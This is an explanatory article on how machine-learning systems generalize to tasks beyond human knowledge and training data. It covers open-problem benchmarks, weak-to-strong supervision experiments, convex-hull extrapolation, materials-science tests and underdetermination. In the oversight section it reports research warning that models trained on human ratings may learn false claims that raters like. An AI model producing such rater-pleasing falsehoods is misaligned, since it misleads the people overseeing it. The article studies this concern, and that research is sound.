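# How AI systems generalize to tasks outside human knowledge and training data

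## Tasks for which no one has the answer

In machine learning, generalization is a trained system's ability to give correct outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. Engineers usually measure it by setting aside examples with known answers, running the system on them and counting the errors. This method doesn't work for some of the tasks people now give AI systems, because no one knows the answers.

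The Hadwiger–Nelson problem in geometry is to find the fewest colours needed to paint every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists the problem among those still open in August 2026. The paper sets out a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, made of conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A weather service faces a different kind of unknown when a storm grows stronger than any in its records, and so does an engineer who wants an optical chip for a job that no existing chip does.

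Suppose a team trains a storm-forecasting model on satellite pictures of past storms. For each picture, a meteorologist has written down her estimate of the peak wind that the storm went on to reach. Her estimates are the *labels*, and she is the *supervisor*, the person or model whose labels or judgments train another model. The *ground truth* is the peak wind that the storm actually reached. It exists whether or not anybody measured it, and her label can differ from it. The colouring problem also has a ground truth, unless the usual axioms of mathematics leave the question undecided, a possibility that Adamczewski and Bloom allow for.

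The *training distribution* is the probability of each kind of input appearing in training. Its *support* is the set of inputs whose probability is above zero. If the team trains only on storms below hurricane force, every hurricane lies outside the support. *Distribution shift* is any difference between training and use. The inputs may change, as when stronger storms arrive, or the relation between input and answer may change. For example, if the sea has warmed and the model receives no sea temperatures, the same picture may now precede a stronger storm. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example from data on gene activity, where that relation can differ between cell types and over time. A method built on decision trees gained accuracy in the setting that supplied its training data, but at other time points it scored an R² of −0.155,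 which is worse than always guessing the average.

A *verifier* is a procedure that tests a proposed answer without needing a known answer to compare it with. For the chip, that means building it and measuring what it does.

### What "novel" can mean

When people call a task novel, they may mean that its answer is unknown to the supervisor, unknown to every human, or absent from the training data.

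Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of imaging and misreads scans from a different machine. The diagnosis is beyond this supervisor, but a colleague may have no trouble with it. Similarly, someone may be able to answer a question that has gone unanswered on one website. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, selected 500 questions from roughly three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept only questions that were at least two years old and had many readers but no replies, then used language models and human reviewers to remove easy or ill-posed ones. They acknowledge that someone may already have solved some of the remaining questions elsewhere.

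An answer can be missing from the training data even if someone knows it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, which collects problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but whose proofs they have never published or posted online. Conversely, a model's training data may include a proof that was printed decades ago in an obscure journal and that no living mathematician remembers. A model that reproduces this proof will appear to have discovered it.

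| Task | Does the supervisor know the answer? | Does any human know it? | Is it in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple science question, with a small model as supervisor | Often not | Yes | Very likely |
| First Proof problem, with its contributor as supervisor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colouring the plane | No | No | No proof is |
| Forgotten proof in an old journal (hypothetical) | No | No | Yes |

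The literature gives 5, 6 and 7 as possible answers to the colouring problem, so the correct number is almost certainly in the training data. The data lacks a proof, but it may already contain much of what one needs. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often arrange known ideas in a new way, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed.

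### Answers that nobody has, and answers that nobody can check

Having no answer in advance is one difficulty. Having no way to check a proposed answer is another, and the two often part company. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that no four fifth powers of positive whole numbers add up to a fifth power. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin found by computer search that

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.$$

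Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so the conjecture, which had stood for almost two centuries, is false. Anyone with a calculator can check this within minutes.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has built a benchmark around problems where testing a proposed solution is feasible but searching through all the candidates would be hopeless. According to *About FrontierMath*, each unsolved problem in the set comes with a custom program that tests proposed solutions, such as whole numbers that are supposed to satisfy an equation. Often, the program can confirm that an object has the required properties but cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses, very roughly, that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution of the kind it can check. Some of the programs also provide only strong numerical evidence, not proof, that a solution is correct.

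Adamczewski and Bloom avoid the one-sidedness by using Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. An AI system may prove either the conjecture or its negation, and a proof that Lean accepts settles the question. However, the problem must be expressible with the definitions in Lean's library, and a system may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it.

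Ordinary research papers have no such checker. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* notes that evaluating them is laborious and error-prone even for humans, and the second round of First Proof used 30 expert referees for 39 submissions. Nie and colleagues use language models as "validators" for a wider range of questions, mainly to rule out false answers, but they warn that the validators are often wrong. To measure how often, they had to use Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions with known answers. Trusting a validator therefore means assuming that its accuracy on answered questions carries over to unanswered ones, the same kind of assumption needed to trust an AI system's answers without a validator.

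Some answers can be checked only after they are needed. Instruments will measure a storm when it arrives, but by then the authorities have already decided whom to evacuate. An engineer can test a chip design by building the chip, but this is expensive. A physical theory is even harder to check if its predictions differ from those of accepted theories only at energies that no accelerator can reach. If a model proposed such a theory, the theory might be true and remain unverified indefinitely.

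### Why the question arises in the oversight of AI

Developers shape AI assistants largely through human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce responses that the second one scores highly. This depends on people who can tell a good response from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) doubt that anyone could judge whether a million lines of extremely complicated code follow the user's intentions and are safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises a similar concern about research by AI systems, whose ideas could become so hard for humans to verify that the result would be an "alien science".

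People who label tasks that no one knows how to answer will make mistakes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may then learn to imitate those mistakes, or to produce false claims that raters like. The alternative is to train the model on easier tasks that people can judge, and hope that it also does well on harder ones that they can't. Nobody can test this directly on tasks beyond human capability, because there are no correct labels to test against. Canavan and colleagues instead used substitute tasks that had correct labels and made the conditions deliberately difficult, for instance by mixing in questions with no definite answer. None of the methods they tried was reliable under these conditions.

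Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, had proposed the best-known substitute experiment in 2023. A weak model plays the part of the human supervisor, and a strong model plays the part of a future system that outstrips humans. They first fine-tuned a small language model (trained it further, on one task) with correct labels. The small model then labelled new examples, errors included, and a much larger model, the student, learned from those labels. For comparison they fine-tuned the large model on correct labels as well, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

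$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when a model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. It can be measured by how much of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling the student recovers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

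Burns and colleagues saw it in almost every setting they tried, though to very different degrees. On a collection of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%, which is discouraging because the training of assistants depends on that task. Changing the training objective to strengthen the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, did not help everywhere, but it raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student.

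Burns and colleagues argue that a strong model can outperform its weaker supervisor because pre-training on a huge body of text has already given the strong model most of the ability, so the supervisor's labels only have to bring it out. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result in a simplified mathematical setting, where the gain over the supervisor requires a good starting point from pre-training and levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias.

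The same explanation limits what the experiment can show about novel tasks. The supervisor didn't know the answers, but humans did, and the team needed those answers to compute a score. Questions much like the simple science questions in the test had also very likely appeared in the pre-training data in some form. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage" and accept that it may make their results too optimistic. They tried to avoid it in one experiment by having AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a vision model pre-trained without class labels. The vision model still did much better than AlexNet, but humans already knew what was in those pictures.

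Results since then have been mixed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to raise the fraction of the gap recovered from 0.23 to 0.97 on a pair of small models, but one of the agents' methods produced no improvement beyond noise on a production model. Jeon and colleagues found that when the supervisor had learned from clean images, the student did worse than the supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image.

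In all these experiments the supervisor labelled every training example, correctly or not. Real supervisors often leave inputs unlabelled. *Coverage expansion* means that the student model performs well on those inputs too. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves a theorem about when to expect this, and illustrates the idea with two crude rules for sorting documents by sentiment. A text that contains "incredible" counts as positive, one that contains "horrible" counts as negative, and any other text gets no label. A student that only weighs individual words can reproduce both rules perfectly and still have no basis for classifying a text that contains neither word. A student that starts from a pre-trained representation of whole sentences does reasonably well on those texts.

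Any reader could confirm that success by looking at the texts, but no one can check an answer to the colouring problem that way. A model that outputs "6" may well be right, since only three answers are possible, but even then no one would have a reason to believe it. A verifier, where one exists, can justify expecting a correct answer to a task of this kind. Without one, we need some reason to think that what the model learned from answered tasks also applies to the new task.

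## What it means for a task to lie outside the training data

A model *interpolates* when a new input falls inside the region its training data covers, and *extrapolates* when the input falls outside it. The distinction depends on where that region ends, which is often defined geometrically.

Suppose the storm-forecasting team describes each storm by two numbers, its width and the air pressure at its centre, and marks every training storm as a dot on a sheet of paper. A rubber band stretched around all the dots would snap tight against the outermost ones. The area inside the band is the *convex hull* of the dots. It consists of every point that is a weighted average of training points:

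$$\text{Hull}(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i x_i \;:\; \alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i=1\Big\}$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the training points and the $\alpha_i$ are the weights. By this definition, a prediction for a new storm is interpolation if the storm lies inside the band and extrapolation if it lies outside. Interpolation seems safer because known storms surround the new one.

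Most inputs take far more than two numbers to describe. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture takes 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. The hull is defined the same way in 3,072 dimensions, but new points hardly ever fall inside it.

### The convex hull in many dimensions

A point lies outside the convex hull of the training data if there is some direction in which it lies further out than every training point. On a sheet of paper, a few dozen training points are enough to make this unlikely. In a hundred dimensions, there are so many directions that a new point almost always lies further out in at least one.

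Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, put a number on this, using a theorem that they credit to the mathematicians Bárány and Füredi. Take $N$ training points and one new point $x$, all at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As they state the theorem, when $d$ grows,

$$P(x\in\text{Hull})\to\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N>2^{d/2}/d\\ 0 & \text{if } N<2^{d/2}/d\end{cases}$$

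For $d=100$ the threshold is $2^{50}/100$, or about $10^{13}$ points. The theorem is about the limit of large $d$, so this number is only illustrative.

It is also far too low. Bárány and Füredi asked how many points one can draw before any of them is likely to land in the hull of the others. One enclosed point among trillions is enough for that, even if a new point would have almost no chance of falling inside. A new point's chance depends on how much of the ball the hull fills. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou's *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) gives the known thresholds. Filling most of a ball takes roughly $d^{d/2}$ points, which is $10^{100}$ in 100 dimensions. Filling most of a cube takes about $2.14^d$, or $10^{33}$. A bound in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018), which does not rely on a limit, implies that if one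 draws $10^{14}$ random points from a 100-dimensional ball, there is a better than 99% chance that every one of them lies outside the hull of the rest. The correction therefore strengthens the case of Balestriero and colleagues.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real photographs, because these are not random points in a ball. They used ResNet18, an image network already trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large collection. The network turns each picture into an *embedding*, a list of 512 numbers that its last layer uses to choose a class. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted how many test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures.

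| Test pictures inside the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Using more of the 512 numbers can only push further pictures out of the hull.

Real pictures may vary in relatively few ways, which would make the effective number of dimensions small. Balestriero and colleagues argue that new pictures can still fall outside the hull of the training data if the data lies on a curved surface. For example, a single number, the angle, fixes a position on a circle. But if the training points all lie on the circle, their hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle, and any new point on the circle falls outside that polygon.

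Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of the dataset's training images in pixel space. The distances were moderate, with the farthest CIFAR-10 test image about a quarter of the hull's diameter away.

Almost every successful prediction by a modern network is extrapolation in the convex-hull sense, meaning that the input lies outside the convex hull of the training data. An ordinary test photograph of a cat counts as extrapolation, and so does a storm stronger than any on record, so the definition cannot separate safe tasks from unsafe ones. Yousefzadeh suggests distinguishing moderate extrapolation, within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope. In his example of the second kind, a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains no digits,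 may confidently classify a handwritten digit as a cat. But he concedes that distance in pixels is a poor guide to which kind of extrapolation a picture requires, since a new background behind the same cat can change the pixels a lot.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the claim that networks extrapolate at all. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then trained a second network to compress the 128 activations in the last hidden layer into a few numbers and reconstruct the activations from them. With eight numbers, and sometimes only four, the reconstructed activations gave nearly the same classification accuracy as the originals. In this compressed space, almost all the test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures.

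This criticism is fair, but compression can itself move points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a many-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and applied eight standard methods for reducing data to two dimensions. The resulting plots no longer showed that every corner was outside. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that the compressed numbers keep what the classifier needs, but not necessarily that they preserve the hull.

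His other result is more useful for deciding whether to trust a prediction. When he compressed each picture to 16 numbers, about half the test pictures fell inside the hull, so he could compare the two halves. A test picture's distance from the nearest training picture predicted errors much better than whether it was inside the hull. Pictures inside the hull but far from any training picture were at risk of error, while the model was usually right about those just outside it and close to the training data. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same possibility but adds that in most practical cases, points outside the hull are still harder to predict.

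### Five other meanings of "outside"

If the hull is unsuitable, there are several other ways to define "outside", and a small proof helps to compare them. Among any 51 different whole numbers from 1 to 100, two must have no common factor greater than 1. The proof joins two *lemmas*, small results that mathematicians reuse in larger arguments. The first is the pigeonhole principle, which says that if 51 objects go into 50 boxes, some box holds at least two. Here the boxes are the pairs 1–2, 3–4 and so on up to 99–100, so two of the chosen numbers share a box and are neighbours. The second lemma is that neighbouring whole numbers have no common factor greater than 1, because any common factor must divide their difference, which is 1.

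This proof is well known, but a language model's training data might contain each of the two lemmas many times and never both together. Would the proof then lie outside the training data?

**Zero training density.** The strictest definition counts an input as outside only if the training distribution could never produce it, meaning that it lies outside the distribution's support. This definition covers deliberate exclusions, such as leaving out every hurricane, and gaps inside the convex hull. If a team trains a model on weak storms and violent ones but on none in between, a middling storm is inside the hull but outside the support. Nobody can observe the support directly, because a text may be missing from a finite collection either by chance or because it could never have been there. The proof doesn't appear in the model's data, but neither does almost any newly written paragraph. If the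 training distribution means the whole process by which people write mathematics, the proof had some small chance of appearing and is inside. The definition also has no degrees, so an input with one chance in a trillion of appearing counts as inside, although the model has almost certainly never trained on anything like it.

**A high ratio of test to training density.** Rare inputs are easier to catch by comparing how often they occur in use and in training:

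$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) describes an image classifier that failed on cows standing on a beach because it had learned to rely on backgrounds such as grassy fields. Suppose beach cows make up 0.1% of the pictures in training and 20% of the pictures in use. The ratio of their share in use to their share in training is 200, so errors on them count 200 times as much toward the average error in use as in training. The ratio compares only inputs, so it misses changes in how the answers depend on them. It also requires a distribution of tasks in use, which an open problem attempted only once doesn't have. If users request number puzzles fifty times as often as they occur in training, the ratio for puzzles as a group is 50, whether the puzzles are routine or new. Nobody could estimate the training density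 for this particular proof well enough to calculate a ratio.

**Distance in a learned representation.** A third approach measures how far the embedding of a new input lies from the embeddings of the training inputs. This distance comes in degrees, and an engineer can compute it before anyone knows the correct answer. It can also reveal novelty that the raw inputs hide. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) shows that an input among the training inputs can still fall outside the hull of their learned features. However, the embedding comes from training on old tasks, so it may not capture what matters in the new one. For example, the text of the proof would probably lie close to other pigeonhole proofs, and so would the same text with "51" changed to "50". The changed version is false because the fifty even numbers from 2 to 100 all share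 the factor 2.

**Known components in a new combination.** *ElemNet* presents a network that predicts the properties of materials from their chemical composition alone, and gives the example of titanium and oxygen. The training set might include many compounds of each element but none containing both, and the network would still have to predict the energy of titanium dioxide. A new proof built from known lemmas is outside the training data in the same way. This definition doesn't account for how hard the combination is to find. Two lemmas form only one pair, but a library of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs, and a long proof may need ten lemmas in the right order. The definition also depends on what counts as a component, since every English text combines the same 26 letters. Experimenters have to test directly how well language models join familiar steps in unfamiliar ways.

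**A method or concept that never occurs.** Finally, the training data may lack an idea that the task requires. A model whose data contained nothing like the pigeonhole principle would have to invent it before writing this proof. The imagined data does contain it, so by this definition the proof counts as inside the training data. This definition comes closest to what people mean when they doubt that a model can have a new idea, but it is hard to apply. A search for "pigeonhole principle" could miss texts that call it Dirichlet's box principle. Mathematicians also usually build new concepts out of old ones, so a method that looks new as a whole may be a new combination of known ideas when examined in more detail.

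A claim that a model succeeded "outside its training data" is incomplete without a definition of that phrase. Experiments can partly settle which definition best predicts failure, and materials science has databases large enough to run them.

### Leaving out parts of the periodic table

Li, Rubungo and colleagues ran over 700 tests of this kind in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), which later appeared in the journal *Communications Materials*. Their models predicted *formation energy*, the energy per atom that a material gains or loses when it forms from pure elements. They treated values from quantum-mechanical calculations as the correct answers, using three databases of about 76,000, 146,000 and one million entries.

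In each test, a model trained on all materials except one group and was then scored on its predictions for that group. A group could be all materials that contain a certain element, all that contain any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or all whose crystals have a certain kind of symmetry. Each group had at least 200 materials. The models included two simple ones built from decision trees, a graph neural network called ALIGNN, which represents a crystal as atoms joined by links, and a language model that took written descriptions of crystals as input.

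The models mostly did well on elements missing from every training example, though a chemist would expect them to struggle. In the 146,000-entry database, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. XGBoost, one of the decision-tree models, reached that level for 68%. Even when Li and colleagues removed the whole fourth, fifth or sixth row of the periodic table, ALIGNN scored between 0.95 and 0.97. It also stayed above 0.95 in every test that removed one of the *space groups*, the finest of the symmetry classes. This is partly because a slight distortion can move a crystal from one symmetry class to another, so the training set still contained crystals very similar to the missing ones.

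The elements that were hard to predict were mostly nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. R² fell below zero for hydrogen and fluorine. Among rows of the periodic table, the models also did worst when the first two, which contain these elements, were left out of training. Training set size was only weakly related to the score, so a shortage of data does not explain these results. Li and colleagues trained another model to correct the errors and traced most of the correction to chemical composition. Composition relates to energy differently for these elements, and the models could not learn that relationship from other elements.

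ALIGNN's predictions for hydrogen and oxygen compounds were systematically too high, but they had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the correct values. They could still have helped a chemist who only wanted to rank candidate materials.

Li and colleagues explain why some of their tests were easy by distinguishing two senses of "outside". A test set is *statistically* outside the training data if some attribute is distributed differently than in training, which was true of all their tests. It is *representationally* outside if its members lie in regions of the model's embedding space that the training data barely covers. To measure this, they projected the embeddings onto two dimensions and estimated the density of training materials around each test material. When they left magnesium compounds out of training, 76% of those compounds still fell in well-covered regions. When they left out oxygen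 compounds, 87% fell outside those regions, and the model's predictions for them had an R² near zero, compared with above 0.9 for the rest.

This suggests that distance in a learned representation predicts failure better than the chemist's intuition does. But density was related to error only on average, and some materials in well-covered regions still had large errors. Li and colleagues also had to choose a density cut-off, and a two-dimensional map can distort the original space, as the experiment with the corners of a cube showed.

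*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* describes GNoME, a set of graph networks that found 2.2 million crystals that count as stable by the standards of earlier work. It reports "emergent out-of-distribution capabilities at scale", including discovery among materials with more than four different elements. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on a different model, ALIGNN, training it on materials with up to four elements and testing it on those with five or more. They found that 92% of the test materials lay in regions well covered by the training data, and that the error fell steadily as training data increased, without the sudden jump that "emergent" usually implies. They conclude that this test measures interpolation. GNoME's crystals are still new, but their novelty is weak evidence that the method would work on chemistry unlike its training data.

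More data did not reliably help in the hard cases. Using the largest database, Li and colleagues left out hydrogen compounds and increased the training set from ten thousand materials to a million. The error on ordinary test materials kept falling, so that score alone would not have revealed that the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold. In the 146,000-entry database, more training data also worsened already poor predictions for fluorine compounds when those were left out of training.

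Scores on ordinary tests seem to predict performance on unfamiliar data in some settings but not in others. In *ChemTorch*, a benchmark for predicting the properties of chemical reactions, the models ranked the same on larger molecules and new reaction types as on ordinary tests. But in Li and colleagues' hardest tests, a simple random forest came first or second despite mediocre scores on ordinary tests. Averages can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that models with better ordinary accuracy often look better on unfamiliar data only because the benchmarks pool very different examples, and that the relationship disappears within some coherent subsets.

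Not all materials studies agree that models handle changes of crystal structure easily. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites work by Omee and colleagues in which graph networks did much worse on structurally unfamiliar materials. The results may differ because removing a symmetry class from the training data leaves near-copies behind. But Li and colleagues also removed whole families of similar structures, and ALIGNN still scored above 0.95 for all but one family, where it scored 0.86. The two studies used different tasks and divided the data differently, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

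### How an unseen element can be familiar

The good results on missing elements depend heavily on how the input describes each element. ALIGNN and the decision-tree models receive information about each element, including its position in the periodic table and its electronegativity, which measures how strongly its atoms attract electrons. Even if no training material contains magnesium, this information places magnesium near calcium, and the model can treat the two alike. The language model receives only the element's symbol, as text. It did well on ordinary tests but was the worst model on most missing-element tests, and Li and colleagues suggest this may be because its input doesn't show which elements are chemically similar.

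Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, compared physical descriptions of elements with *one-hot encoding*, which represents each element as a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position, so magnesium is no more like calcium than like neon. Physical descriptions gave significantly better predictions on unfamiliar materials, especially when the training set was small. Li and colleagues got good results with only about 1,200 structures, made from the six elements from chromium to copper. When they left out one element at a time, XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on an ordinary random split.

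*Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks* (2026) points out that a graph network always receives some prior information about an element, even if none of its training compounds contained that element. Until the training set includes labelled compounds of the element, the element's input features are its only connection to the chemistry the model has learned. People who already knew which elements resemble each other chose those features, and the model's prediction depends on their choice.

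## Why training data cannot settle the answer outside its support

If no training compound contains magnesium, a rule that treats magnesium like calcium and a rule that treats it like neon can fit every training compound equally well. Choosing between them requires other information, such as the periodic table. This is an example of *underdetermination*, in which the evidence is compatible with more than one conclusion. It affects every model trained on a limited region of inputs, because infinitely many rules agree everywhere in that region and disagree outside it.

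A short construction proves this. Suppose the training examples come from the curve $y=\sin x$ for $x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. For any number $c$, define

$$g_c(x)=\begin{cases}\sin x & \text{if } x\le\pi\\ \sin x + c\,e^{-1/(x-\pi)} & \text{if } x>\pi\end{cases}$$

Every $g_c$ equals the sine throughout the training region. It has no jump or corner at $\pi$, because the added term and all its derivatives start from zero there. At $2\pi$, the sine is 0 and $g_c$ is about $0.73c$, which can be any number. Holding back some of the training examples as a test doesn't help choose among these functions, since every $g_c$ gets the same score on those examples.

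### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the argument its best-known form in the 1950s. In one version of his example, a thing is *grue* if someone observes it before 1 January 2100 and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. These observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims predict different colours for an emerald first observed in 2100.

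Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as contrived because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date in their definition depends on which words a speaker starts with. He defined *bleen* as blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2100, and bleen otherwise".

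David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify expecting the future to resemble the past without reasoning in a circle. Goodman's puzzle remains even if one grants that the future will resemble the past, because past emeralds resembled one another in being grue as well as green. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have long used in successful predictions. That preference comes from the history of a language, and examining more emeralds before 2100 could not supply it.

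### Two curves that nearly agree

The curves $g_c$ are as contrived as "grue", but familiar functions can also be hard to tell apart. The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine is

$$T_9(x)=x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}$$

The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of the sine function around 0 differs from the sine by at most about 0.007 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The sine is 0 at both $2\pi$ and $3\pi$, but the polynomial is about 11.9 at $2\pi$ and about 796 at $3\pi$.

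In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) gave models one of these curves between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ and tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They measured the average error as a percentage of the average size of the correct values, so a model that always outputs zero scores 100%. They tested an ordinary neural network; TimesFM, a forecasting model pre-trained on many time series; and SINDy, which searches for a short formula, in this case one made of powers of $x$.

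| Model | Input | Curve supplied | Error if the sine is correct | Error if the polynomial is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | $x$ | Sine | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Neural network | $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ | Sine | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Neural network | $x$ | Polynomial | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| TimesFM | Past values | Sine | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| TimesFM | Past values | Polynomial | 9.5% | 99.8% |
| SINDy | $x$ | Sine | Over 9,999% | 42.5% |
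| SINDy | $x$ | Polynomial | Over 9,999% | 0.0% |

The first two networks had the same architecture and the same 0.3% error inside the training region. Outside it, the first failed, while the second did well because its input already contained the answer. Their training scores gave no indication of this difference. SINDy fitted the sine with 0.0% error inside the region but continued it as a polynomial outside. TimesFM continued both curves as something close to a sine, which was right for one and wrong for the other.

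Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any test inside the training region can identify the true curve when measurements are noisy. For at least one of the two candidates,

$$P(\text{correct choice})\le\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square gap between the curves inside the region, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and the polynomial, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0015. With 1,000 examples and noise of 0.1, the limit is about 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A million examples could tell these two curves apart. But for the sine and any $g_c$, $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, so the limit stays at 50% for any amount of data.

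Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that this limit did not apply to the experiment in the table, which had no noise. A precise enough comparison could in principle have distinguished the curves, but standard methods still made mistakes. Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, to choose among four kinds of input features for the sine. It picked the right kind in 81% of 300 trials. Testing the candidates on labelled examples from just beyond the training region picked the right kind every time, because the candidates begin to diverge there. This helps when such labels are available, but it only extends the region with known answers and does not settle what happens beyond the new edge.

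### Reweighting and error bounds

Statisticians have a standard remedy for differences between training and use, called *importance weighting*. It multiplies the error on each training example by the density ratio $w(x)$, so each of the beach cows would count 200 times. When the training data covers every input that can occur in use,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\text{error}]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\cdot\text{error}]$$

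This also assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the frequencies of inputs change but the relation between input and answer does not.

An input's weight is the ratio of its test density to its training density, so it can grow without limit as the training density approaches zero. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work avoids this problem by assuming that the ratio is bounded or known exactly. Where the training density is zero, the ratio is undefined, and there are no training examples to weight.

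Suppose 30% of the storms a model must forecast are hurricanes, but its training data contains none. If its average error is 1 on weaker storms and 10 on hurricanes, its true average error is $0.7\times1+0.3\times10=3.7$. Reweighting the training examples to match how often each kind of storm occurs in use gives an error of only 0.7, because there are no hurricanes to reweight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the reweighted error is too low whenever some inputs in use fall outside the training support, provided that the error measure is always positive. Their solution is to add labelled examples from the missing region to the training set. A weather service could collect these after a few hurricanes, but no such examples exist for questions that no one has answered.

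Another approach tries to bound the error on a new domain in advance. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider rules that sort inputs into two classes. Write $S$ for the source domain, which supplies the training labels, and $T$ for the target domain, where people will use the rule. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule $h$ in a given class $H$ satisfies

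$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\hat d_{H\Delta H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda$$

- $\epsilon_T(h)$ is the error rate on the target domain, the unknown quantity.
- $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate on the source domain. Labelled source examples are enough to estimate it.
- $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how different the domains are. For each pair of rules in $H$, compare how often the two rules disagree in each domain, then take twice the largest difference. This needs inputs from both domains but no labels, although computing it exactly can be infeasible.
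- The square root allows for chance in the samples. It shrinks as $m'$, the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, grows. The number $d$ measures how flexible the class $H$ is.
- $\lambda$ is the lowest value of $\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_T(h)$ that any single rule in $H$ can achieve. It is small only if one rule works well in both domains.

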